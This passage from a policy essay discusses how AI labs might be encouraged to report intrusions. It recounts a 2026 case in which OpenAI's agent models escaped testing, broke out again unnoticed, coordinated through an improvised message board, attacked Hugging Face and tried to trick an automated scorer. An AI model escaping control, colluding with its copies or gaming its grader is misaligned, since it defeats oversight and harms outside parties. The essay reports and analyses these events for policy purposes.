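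OpenAI therefore came forward within about a day of finding out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Three days after the announcement, others in the industry were publicly demanding more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

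The details made OpenAI look worse. In August the company said that its staff had found an earlier escape and cleaned up the affected system, but that the models broke out again two days later and no one noticed. METR and Redwood, research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 copies of the models, working as agents, had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents could already produce answers to the hacking test. They were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

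Politicians responded quickly. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and ordered it to keep its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Congressman Greg Casar, who had already called for mandatory testing, wanted Altman and Amodei to testify. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding information about their security. Anthropic was included because it had just disclosed its own models' break-ins. Meta had made a similar disclosure. By early December, Congress had not passed a law in response.

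California went further on November 16, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance. The state is seeking a court order, repayment of money and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. The penalties might be trivial for OpenAI, depending on how the court counts violations. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could be real government control, though a judge would impose it after a trial or a hearing.

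The complaint also shows how officials can use what a lab tells them. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly reporting only 27 such incidents. Bonta's lawyers put both numbers in the complaint. But YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that they also objected to OpenAI answering a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. A lab's lawyers could conclude that OpenAI should have disclosed either less or more.

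An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The complaint is reasonable, although OpenAI's agents had done considerably more than the other labs' models seem to have.

Silence would probably not have protected OpenAI. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. If investigators had traced the agents to OpenAI while it was still denying or hiding its role, the company would have faced the same lawsuit with a weaker defense.

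### Victim or source of danger?

Officials mostly blamed China when labs reported distillation, but they blamed OpenAI when its models attacked someone else. A lab that reports a state intrusion would want officials to treat it like the labs that reported distillation, because a foreign government has committed a crime against it.

But a stolen model can also hurt people outside the lab. If China could use the model to hack American companies, or if the weights leaked to criminals, officials would have reason to treat the lab as the source of the danger. Stolen algorithmic secrets would probably cause less alarm, because the thief would still need time and computing power to turn them into a model.

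The lab's conduct would matter too. Officials treated Google as a victim in 2010, but a government board blamed Microsoft in 2024 for a preventable intrusion. A lab that lost its weights through a previously unknown software flaw would get more sympathy than one that had ignored warnings from its own staff.

California's case against OpenAI suggests how a lawyer might argue against a lab after a theft. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them with poor oversight in a flawed environment. A theft by a foreign state would be at least as foreseeable. Faisal notes that Anthropic has admitted it doesn't guard its more powerful models well enough. The company could fairly reply that it had been honest about a problem no lab had solved, but a lawyer could answer that it kept building the models anyway.

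A lab that reports a state intrusion would probably be seen as a victim at first, but could lose that status as details came out. It would be in a stronger position if it had found the intruder itself and reported quickly, and if it could show that the weights were safe.

### An office that can't give orders

Sending reports to an office that can't regulate the lab could make reporting less frightening, and the Senate inquiry offers some evidence that this works. More than 80 companies had contracts that required them to report certain break-ins to Transportation Command, which was also their customer. Between October 2010 and August 2013, the command received two reports. In one year, six of the command's contractors reported ten successful intrusions to the Defense Department's reporting center, which ran an information-sharing program for defense companies and normally kept victims' names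 confidential.

This comparison is suggestive, but the companies may have avoided the command for reasons other than fear. Several thought the contract covered fewer break-ins than the command intended, and in one contract the reporting duty was an option that the command had never activated. Some companies were also slow to tell the center, including one that waited between four and nearly seven months.

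CISA already receives intrusion reports from companies in general, and existing law limits how regulators may use those reports. A separate office for AI labs could add experts who understand what a stolen model could do. But it could not stop the NSA from discovering an intrusion on its own, or the White House from using its own powers. It also couldn't make a careless lab fix its security.

### Limits on passing a report on

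A lab might also want a promise that the people who receive its report won't share it with others. Congress made such a promise to some defense contractors in 2013, when it barred the Defense Department from sharing their reports outside the department without the contractor's consent.

The Senate committee worried that this would keep urgent information from the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Its findings show that even mild limits on sharing can cause trouble. Defense agencies needed the FBI's permission to share what the bureau had told them. The FBI received no requests about the 15 intrusions and other incidents it had identified, so Transportation Command didn't know about almost all of them.

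A better limit would be to share the technical details but withhold the victim's name. Other labs could then learn how the hackers got in without learning which lab was hacked or what it lost. But there are so few frontier labs that people might easily guess the victim.

The limits are also likely to have an exception for the cases a lab fears most. The Defense Department's reporting center could reveal a victim's identity when national security was at stake, and officials would almost certainly say it was if China had taken a frontier model.

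### Protection for labs that report quickly

Congress could promise lower penalties to a lab that reported within, say, 72 hours. In the example above, this would reduce *r* or *C* for a lab that reported and leave *s* and *D* unchanged for one that did not. A lab would then have a reason to report even if discovery were unlikely.

It is hard to decide when the 72 hours should begin. OpenAI looks prompt if they begin when it realized that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but slow if they begin when its systems recorded the first signs. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Starting the 72 hours only when a lab is certain could reward labs for not looking very hard, but almost no lab would qualify if they started with the first suspicious log entry.

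This protection would cover only penalties for the lab that reported. It would not stop Congress from writing stricter rules for every lab, and it would do little against an emergency export order. It might also let a lab escape responsibility for very poor security by reporting the intrusion quickly. Congress could reduce that danger by excluding labs that had knowingly ignored serious flaws, but those labs would then still have a reason to conceal an intrusion.

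### How aviation does it

Aviation has combined these ideas for decades. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the airline whose plane crashed.

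The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting program. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if it was accidental and the pilot has a clean recent record.

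The program is a good model for warning other labs about mistakes and near misses. It fits a successful state intrusion less well, because the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A lab whose weights had been stolen would be more like an airline after a crash than a pilot after a close call. NASA also receives tens of thousands of reports a year, which makes any one pilot hard to identify. And a state attacker could read the published reports to find out what investigators know, a risk pilots don't face.

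The FAA has a separate program for airlines, which is closer to what a lab would need. An airline that discovers it has accidentally broken a safety rule can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, stops the violation and agrees on a lasting fix. It generally has to report the problem before the FAA learns of it from somebody else, so an airline that waits may lose the protection. The FAA can offer this because it already licenses and inspects airlines. A lab would get the same deal only from a regulator with similar powers, and that kind of regulation is part of what the lab feared.
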